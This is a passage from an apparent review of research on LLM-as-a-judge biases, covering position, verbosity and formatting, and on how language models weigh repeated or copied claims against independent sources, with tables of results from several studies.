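The verdict reverses, but each summary gets the extra point once, so the averages differ by the correct 0.5. Write q for the true difference between A and B, b for the bonus, and e₁ and e₂ for the random errors in the two comparisons:

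difference with A first = q + b + e₁

difference with B first = q − b + e₂

average = q + (e₁ + e₂) / 2

Averaging over both orders cancels a constant position bonus but only reduces the random errors. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, an unbiased judge that compares the summaries once picks the worse one 40% of the time. Averaging over both orders lowers this to 36%, and lowering it much further would take many more comparisons. Swapping the order also doesn't reduce a preference for long answers, because an answer is the same length in either position.

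A judge can have a high conflict rate without position bias. One that decided by coin toss would reverse half its verdicts when the answers were swapped, so experimenters also check whether one position wins more often than the other.

### Judges in 2023

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice and showed both answers to three judges in both orders:

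| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The answers came from the same model and were often hard to tell apart, so a small bias was enough to reverse a verdict. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of pairs and the second in 28.7%, which suggests that some of its earlier bias was toward the label "Assistant A".

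Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won on 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 66 questions, although the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. With GPT-4 as the judge, the swap changed 37 verdicts. It changed only four when GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the clearly weaker Alpaca-13B, so the order mattered most when the answers were close in quality.

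GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, favoured the first answer in Zheng and colleagues' test and the second in Wang and colleagues'. Zheng and colleagues asked the model for a verdict, while Wang and colleagues asked it for two scores, so the direction of the bias may depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

Wang and colleagues then tried to improve the judges by asking GPT-4 to give its reasons before its scores, sampling three responses in each order and averaging the scores. GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 52.7% to 62.5%, while individual annotators averaged 71.7%. Six samples in a single order reached 60.9% at the same cost. Most of the gain therefore came from giving reasons first and averaging several samples, and balancing the order improved agreement by about one question in 80.

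Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list before the original, so five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. When the two answers were identical, all three models called a tie.

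GPT-4 resisted this crude padding but still favoured longer answers in ordinary comparisons. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, generated 100 answers to each of three writing tasks and found that GPT-4 almost always chose the longer of two answers when one was much longer. This does not prove bias, because the longer answers may have been better, so they then tested GPT-4 on conversations for which people had already recorded a preference. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often with those who had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of this gap, which is zero for a judge that agrees equally often in both cases, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

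People also tended to choose longer responses in Saito and colleagues' data, though, and in the multilingual comparisons of *PARIKSHA* (2024) they favoured longer answers slightly more than the judge models did. So a judge can match human preferences perfectly and still have a verbosity bias.

### Win rates at equal length

The length of a model's answers can greatly affect its score on AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chatbots. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is the model's average probability of winning. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model, which scores 50% against itself by definition, scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

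Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / sd(ΔL)) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Here θₘ and θ_b are the general quality of the tested model and the baseline, and ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term accounts for the difficulty γₓ of instruction x, which may affect the two models differently. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, and tanh flattens for large values, so a huge difference in length counts little more than a moderate one.

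The length-controlled win rate is the average win probability with the length term set to zero. For example, suppose the quality difference is −0.4, φ is 1, and the difficulty term is left out. If a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the sum is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives a win rate of 59%. Without the length term, the win rate is 40%.

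After this correction, the concise prompt scored 41.9% and the detailed prompt 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, this improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The correction creates a new way to cheat, because a developer could deliberately cut short the answers on which a model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. The correction also has a limit, since the regression can estimate the effect of length only if each model produces both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points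 out that AlpacaEval does not check this.

The regression treats length as something to remove, but a longer answer often contains more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

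Hu and colleagues tested each part while trying to hold the other steady. Pasting the same answer three times left the information mass unchanged, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt that asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2%. They also proposed AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a baseline of similar length, so it needs no regression.

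The decomposition explains why judges can rate repetitive answers lower and still rate long answers higher. But conditional entropy doesn't measure importance. A sentence about a lamp post can add as much entropy to a summary of the bridge report as the sentence about the crack.

### Padding and truncation

If longer answers sometimes contain more content, an experiment must be designed to separate the effects of length and content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) does this with two sets of answer pairs and five judge models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The judging took place between April and June 2025, so all five models are older than today's leading ones.

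In the 50 padding pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded a short answer with elaboration but no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Soumik scored each judge by

padding score = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share for the shorter answer

Each of the 25 truncation pairs consisted of a full answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy cut off at the end of a sentence, at about 40% of the full length. The judge should choose the longer answer in these pairs because the shorter one lacks information.

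Neither set is enough alone. A judge that cares only about length will choose the complete answer every time, so truncation cannot expose it. A judge that ignores both length and content will do well on padding. The combination separates them:

| Kind of judge | Padding score | Accuracy on truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows length only | strongly positive | near 1 |
| Follows content | zero or slightly negative | near 1 |
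| Ignores both | zero | about 0.5 |
| Always prefers the shorter answer | strongly negative | near 0 |

With a simple prompt, the five judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Padding score | Accuracy on truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Claude and GPT-4o behave like judges that follow content. Llama and the two Gemini models have a verbosity bias, but they probably respond to content as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.40 means that it chose the longer answer in at most 70% of the padding pairs, but it chose it in every truncation pair. In both sets, the longer answer was two to three times the length of the other. The content missing from the truncated answers seems to explain the difference, although a judge may also notice that a truncated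 answer stops abruptly.

The scores are less precise than they look. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance unless nearly all its other verdicts were ties. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the intended expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept them and scored them by actual length, so these pairs measure a preference between two versions of an answer more than a response to padding. Some readers may also find the added detail useful.

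Soumik measured position bias with 50 pairs of identical answers, and the two positions differed by at most 0.04 for every judge. Soumik concludes that position bias has become negligible, but the test is too easy to show this. Even the judges of 2023 called identical answers a tie, yet they reversed many verdicts on similar answers when the order was swapped. Soumik's data show more sensitivity to order on real answers from MT-Bench. When a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie, ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o.

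Formatting had a larger effect than order or length. Four judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time.

### Which corrections improved the verdicts

Soumik also tested whether better procedures bring judges closer to human preferences on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The swap procedure asks twice and calls a tie if the verdicts differ. The rubric asks for scores on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Step-by-step prompts ask for an analysis before the verdict, and the combined strategy uses all three. Agreement with the human labels, in per cent, was:

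| Judge | Simple prompt | Swap | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

With 20 comparisons against the simple prompt, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. After correction, the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained significant in both statistical analyses. The step-by-step gain for Claude remained significant in a regression that accounted for the difficulty of each comparison, but not in McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one procedure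 was right and the other wrong. No gain from swapping alone remained significant.

On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, judging each pair in both orders lowered agreement from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o. Much of the drop comes from counting a reversed verdict as a tie. If a judge reverses its verdict on 15% of pairs, asking once gets about half of those pairs right, but a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Averaging the scores from both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this loss. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%.

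The strategies that improved agreement did not reduce verbosity bias overall. With the combined strategy, Claude's padding score moved from −0.12 to +0.14, GPT-4o's moved from −0.04 to +0.28, and Llama's rose to +0.56. Longer analysis may give a judge more chances to credit elaboration. Claude's score may also have risen because it declared fewer ties, which fell from 98 to 50 on MT-Bench with the combined strategy. If the people who labelled MT-Bench preferred longer answers, a judge could agree with them more often by becoming more biased toward length.

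### Results from newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed every MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's win rate was from one half. The bias was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown almost no bias between identical answers in Soumik's test, had a bias of 0.125 here, so one position won about five comparisons in eight.

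Judges often reversed more of their verdicts when the comparisons were harder. Among 16 judges, the median share of reversed verdicts was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in models that offer it, so their figures may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

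Stable verdicts are no protection against bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it saw the same pair in the same order again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, because it favoured the same position each time. Nor does a model have one fixed direction of bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but the second answer in experiments by Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*

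Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and concluded that verbosity bias has become small under their prompt. GPT-4o-mini had the highest correlation, 0.010. But in Xu and colleagues' test, the same model always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content when the added clauses sounded authoritative. It penalised padding that was obvious filler.

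The difference in design can explain this. Norman and colleagues used natural answers, which differ in content as well as length. If a judge rewards impressive elaboration and penalises rambling, the two effects can cancel out in a correlation. Xu and colleagues held the content fixed, so their result is better evidence of a cue effect. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) used a similar method with judges that also accept images. It paired each response with a wordier version with the same meaning, and found the judges more vulnerable to verbosity than to order.

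Xu and colleagues also proved that comparisons alone cannot reveal how much of a judge's preference is bias. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred) = logistic[ θₐ − θ_b + c · (xₐ − x_b) + κ ]

where θ is an answer's true quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is the bonus for the first position. If every θ rises by δ · x and c falls by δ, all the probabilities stay the same. An elaborate answer of quality 2 with a bonus of 1 looks exactly like one of quality 3 without a bonus. More data can't help. Across 48 sets of verdicts, multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 added no information about c.

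Comparing a terse and an elaborate version of the same content solves the problem, because the quality terms cancel and the comparison measures c directly. The swap test identifies κ in the same way, by changing the order of the answers while keeping their content the same. AlpacaEval's regression avoids the problem by estimating one quality for each model across hundreds of answers of varying length. This works only if a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, apart from the effect of length itself.

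That assumption affects the results. On one adversarial part of LLMBar, where human labels rarely favour the longer answer, Xu and colleagues used the human labels to fit a correction for length and format, which raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. In SummEval, a collection of machine summaries rated by people, longer summaries tended to have higher ratings. There, a length correction without human labels lowered the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

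Among the 15 judges that Xu and colleagues tested, the preference for elaboration was strongest in cheap models. The estimate of c was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was −0.50, which indicates a preference for terse answers. These estimates depend on the assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated, which Xu and colleagues built into the test answers.

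Models that judge speech have similar biases. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) had audio models compare spoken answers. In tied pairs, all the models preferred the longer answer, and the order of the answers also affected their verdicts. The best procedure still ranked 13 speech systems much as people did, with a correlation of 0.91. Errors in single verdicts can average out over many comparisons, unless a system consistently benefits from them by giving longer answers.

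### Preference and importance

A judge with little position bias can still be poor at telling which answer is better. In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 0.013, but its agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench was 0.37, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On this agreement scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The tests that do measure a content effect give little evidence about whether judges recognise importance. Truncation removes the last 60% of an answer, whatever it contains, so a judge can pick the complete version without identifying which missing sentence mattered. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and defined quality as the number of true ones minus the number of false ones, which gives every statement the same weight. A test of importance would need two accurate summaries of the bridge report, equal in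 length, one mentioning the crack and the other the lamp posts. A judge that preferred the summary with the crack, whichever summary came first, would be responding to the choice of content.

Whether extra length counts as padding also depends on what is important. For each of 304 simple prompts, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, such as "Paris" for a question about a capital. They counted the characters beyond that length in a model's answer as padding. The median excess differed about tenfold across 76 models. This method works because people can agree on what a question about a capital requires, and Borisov and colleagues revised or removed prompts that lacked such agreement. People rarely agree in this way about summaries, as the crowd workers in Kryściński and colleagues'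 experiment showed.

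## The same claim repeated

An official reads in the inspector's report, a council press release and the local newspaper that the girder crack has reached 11 millimetres. If the press office and the newspaper both copied the inspector, all three reports rest on one measurement. A repetition effect occurs when repeating a claim changes a judgment without adding evidence. Most experiments on it concern belief, though two also collected importance ratings. Several small and older models accepted a claim more readily after seeing copies of it, and in one experiment a second copy outweighed a more credible source. In another test, some of the strongest recent models discounted copies almost perfectly, but the prompt stated how the reports depended on one another.

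### The illusory truth effect in people and in GPT-3

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in 1977. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the 1977 experiment, in which college students rated 60 statements in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions and others appeared only once. The students rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists usually explain this by fluency, meaning that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

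In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants generated by text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 of them for truth, interest, sentiment or importance on a six-point scale, then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the second prompt listed the ratings it had given in the first.

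Let r be a statement's average rating without earlier exposure and r′ its average rating after exposure. Griffin and colleagues fitted the line

r′ = r + offset + tilt · (r − 3.5)

where 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the shift for a statement in the middle, and a negative tilt means that statements with high ratings gain less. For truth, the offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, with tilts of −0.15 and −0.18. Earlier exposure would therefore raise GPT-3's truth rating of a statement from 2.0 to about 2.8, or from 5.0 to about 5.3.

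In this experiment, exposure affected truth ratings but did not significantly change importance ratings in either people or GPT-3 (offsets of −0.11 and 0.00, respectively). The effect on truth ratings disappeared when the participant had already rated the statement for truth in the first round. GPT-3's ratings did not always match people's, however. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, while people gave it 2.0.

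### When repetition is evidence

A reader who believes a claim more after a second report is not always making a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the size of the correct change:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if it is false)

Suppose a source is three times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. Its report triples the odds that the claim is true, so even odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second source that checked the claim independently triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. A newspaper that reprints whatever the first source publishes would have carried the claim whether it was true or false. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 75%.

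| Agreeing reports | All independent | One report and its copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% |

Many real cases fall between these columns. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire-service report would give him a little more evidence than the second copy, but less than two newspapers that did their own reporting.

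Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate such intermediate cases exactly. In their setting each report is right 65% of the time, and several reports may draw on one source. The table shows how much three agreeing reports from the same source are worth, depending on the correlation between their errors, and where they should move even odds:

| Correlation | Worth in independent reports | Correct probability |
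|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Readers rarely know how correlated the reports are. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule that uses only the content of the reports can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent. In the first example, two agreeing reports justify 90% if they are independent and 75% if they are copies. A reader who always answers 82.5% will be 7.5 points off in both cases, and any other fixed answer is further off in one of them. To do better, the reader needs information about where the reports came from, such as an agency credit. Identical wording often suggests copying, but paraphrasing removes that clue.

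Copying is common in the news that models read. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-duplicates and matched 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and lacked many of the originals. Most of the matches examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndicated content.

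This calculation concerns truth, but repetition can be better evidence of importance, as Luhn assumed in 1958, because an editor who reprints a story has judged it worth the space. A model might therefore be right to let repetition affect its rating of importance somewhat without changing its belief in the claim, the opposite of what Griffin and colleagues found.

### Importance ratings after a simulated news feed

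Bouleimen and colleagues ran the most direct test of importance, reusing Griffin and colleagues' 100 statements in a simulated social network. They told a model to act as a user scrolling through a news feed, who could comment on, share or ignore each post. The model saw five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, at a random position, and the other 15 posts each appeared once. Then, in the same conversation, the model rated the repeated statement and three new claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

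Each rating phase asked about truth, importance, interest or sentiment. Every statement took its turn as the repeated one in ten different sets of feeds, and each set ran three times. With four models, three of them at two settings for randomness, this produced 336,000 ratings, a quarter of them for importance. The table shows how much higher the models rated a claim after seeing it five times than when it was new to them:

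| Model | Importance | Truth | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.18 | +1.01 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.61 | +0.98 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues use the pattern to distinguish two explanations. An illusory truth effect should raise truth ratings in particular, whereas a mere exposure effect, in which familiarity makes everything about a statement seem better, should raise all four ratings. They interpret Gemma's results as illusory truth, because its truth ratings rose most, and Qwen's as mere exposure. GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings did not change significantly.

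Qwen had the largest shift for stated salience, at 1.18 points. This is about a fifth of the scale's range and larger than the model's shift for truth. The statement was the same in both conditions, so the shift is a cue effect. If Qwen treated the bridge report the same way, five mentions of the flaking paint could lead it to rate the paint above a crack that deserved a rating one point higher.

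Repetition also made some models distinguish less between statements. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted the same kind of line as Griffin and colleagues, with 4 as the midpoint. For Gemma's importance ratings at the more random setting, the offset was 0.88 and the tilt −0.55. A statement rated 2 when new would get about 4.0 after repetition, and one rated 6 would get about 5.8. The gap shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.8, so repetition reduced the content effect as well as adding to the score. Some of this narrowing may be noise, since extreme averages tend to move towards the middle when measured again.

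The small decrease in Llama's importance ratings is less certain than the table suggests. The −0.15 comes from a statistical model that pools all the ratings. In separate regressions on each statement's averages, the shift was +0.08 at one randomness setting and −0.10 at the other, and neither differed significantly from zero.

The design does not establish what caused the shifts. It compares five appearances with none, so the first appearance might account for most of the change. The model may also have commented on the post or shared it up to five times, and its comments were still in the conversation when it gave the rating. If they were enthusiastic, it could have rated the claim highly to be consistent with them. The model might also have taken the claim's presence in every feed as a sign that many people were sharing it, which could be a reasonable basis for judging it important on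 a social network. A version with one appearance, and another in which the model read the feeds without reacting, would separate these possibilities.

The ratings also depended on the other posts. About 24% of the variation in ratings came from differences between statements and 25% from differences between the sets of feeds, while repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together explained about 6%. The 6% figure is low partly because the effects of repetition differed so much between models.

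### One extra copy against a more credible source

When sources contradict each other, a model can rely on their credibility, how many of them agree, or how often a claim appears in the text. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated the effects of these cues in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families.

Schuster and colleagues used invented people, buildings, companies and other entities so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. In each of 7,440 conflicts, two tables described the same entity but disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. A multiple-choice question then asked for that detail. The researchers recorded each model's probabilities for answers A and B, with the tables in both orders to balance out position bias.

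They defined the source preference as the change in probability when the tables receive sources:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when table A is attributed to a government agency and table B to a social media account. Its preference for the government source is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for A that is unrelated to the source. On average, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. All the sources were invented, with names such as "@GrantedMortal7505".

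Schuster and colleagues then gave the weaker side more support. A government agency stood behind one answer, and social media accounts stood behind the other. They varied how many accounts agreed and how many tables contained the claim, and measured how far the preference moved from the case with one account and one table. The average shifts, in percentage points, were:

| | Claim in one table | Claim in two identical tables |
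|---|---|---|
| One account | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 |
| Two accounts | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Moving down a column adds a source with almost no change in the amount of text, and moving across a row adds a copy of the table without changing the sources. The second account added 6.2 points when one table named both accounts and 3.9 when each had its own table. The second table added about 30 points for one account and 28 for two. So nearly all of the majority's apparent influence came from the repeated text. In both conditions with two tables, every model came to prefer the social media claim over the government agency's.

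The models responded to the wrong feature, according to the calculation for independent sources. A second table from the same account adds no evidence, whereas a second account could add some because it might have checked the claim independently. The order of the tables probably doesn't explain the result, because Schuster and colleagues averaged over all the orders. But the result does depend on a narrow task, in which the model had to choose A or B immediately, without reasoning. In tests without repetition, the researchers also offered a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, so forcing a choice probably didn't create the preferences between sources. The researchers did not report the same check for repeated tables.

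Schuster and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that told the models to identify which sources supported each option, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. The warning moved preferences back towards the government source, but usually not far enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning one small model worked better than the warning.

### Paraphrases against different documents

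Exact copies are easy to remove from a model's input, but a search for a disputed question often returns several pages that make the same argument in different words. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset built to compare such paraphrases with documents from separate web pages. It has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?", and 15,058 paragraphs that support one answer or the other.

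For the main test, Naphade first recorded a model's answer without documents, then added documents that all supported the opposite answer, up to a limit of ten. In one condition these were distinct documents. In the other they were rewordings of a single document, which GPT-4o had written. The table shows how often the model changed its answer, averaged over 200 questions, and how many documents it needed on average in the cases where it did:

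| Model | Changed, distinct | Changed, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often with paraphrases than with distinct documents, by 6 to 12 points. For Llama-3.1-70B, however, distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect and concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus.

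However, the comparison does not control for the strength of the documents. The dataset labels each document as strong, medium or weak based on its citations and expert testimony, but Naphade considered the labels too subjective to use in the experiments. About 75% of the documents are weak. For the question of whether diamond mining helps development, one document counted as evidence for "No" is a bibliography entry for an article about small-scale mining in Liberia. A series of distinct documents will include texts like this, which contain almost no argument. If the one document that GPT-4o reworded contained a clear argument, all its paraphrases would too. The paraphrases may also be more clearly written than the web pages. Averaging over 200 questions reduces chance differences between documents, but not systematic differences like these.

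The crossover is another reason for caution. With only one document in the prompt, neither condition contains any repetition. If distinct documents already had an advantage then, it must have come from the texts themselves, and the two conditions did not start out equal. The distinct condition would also usually run out of documents well before ten, since an average question has about 4.6 on each side, whereas GPT-4o could always write another paraphrase.

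A fairer test would paraphrase each document in turn. For three documents that support the same answer, it would compare the effect of all three together with the average effect of three sets, each containing one document and two paraphrases of it. Each document would then be represented equally in both conditions. Without such a test, GroupQA shows that paraphrases of one argument can persuade a model, but not that they persuade it better than independent evidence of the same quality.

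Repetition had less influence when the models had already seen both sides. Naphade started some tests with one document for each answer and then added more on one side. The models changed their answers less often, and further paraphrases soon stopped having much effect. In these tests, distinct documents had more influence than paraphrases on Llama-3.1-70B, but paraphrases still had more influence on the smaller models in some settings.

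With equal evidence on both sides, Llama-3.1-70B was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first. This effect is small, but it is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that models devoted a large share of a summary to the first source.

Asking a model which document influenced it does not reliably detect any of this. Naphade showed Llama-3.1-70B all the documents for a question and asked which one's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to find which one actually did. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions. Guessing would be right on roughly 11%, since each question had about nine documents. When the set of documents is balanced, removing any one may change the probabilities very little, so the true ranking could itself rest on small differences. Similarly, models' importance ratings only weakly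 match their own selections in summaries.

Asking the models to reason step by step shifted their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. But they had given an answer before this instruction, so their reasoning may only have justified that answer. The test does not show what a thinking model would do.

### Reprints from different outlets

These three studies used small or older models. The largest open model among them has 72 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano is a small version of GPT-5. Metales and colleagues tested two small models alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a design that comes closer to ordinary news. They gave each model a claim about an invented person and one or more reports of it from invented outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that the models accepted:

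| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

Without a report, the models accepted almost none of these claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because nothing in the prompt distinguished the two. The results for false claims therefore measure how the models count evidence, not how well they detect lies.

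Three reprints greatly increased acceptance by the two small models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most claims after a single report, so its acceptance could not rise much. The effect persisted when "Unsure" was an option alongside true and false. In that test, phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three reprints.

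Llama 3.2 3B's acceptance depended entirely on the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Schuster and colleagues tested a model of the same name and size and found that a second table from the same account was enough to reverse its preference. A difference between the tasks could explain this. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two conflicting details and measured probabilities, whereas Metales and colleagues let it reject the claim altogether. A repeated table may be enough to change which of two answers the model prefers, but not enough to make it accept a claim that it can reject.

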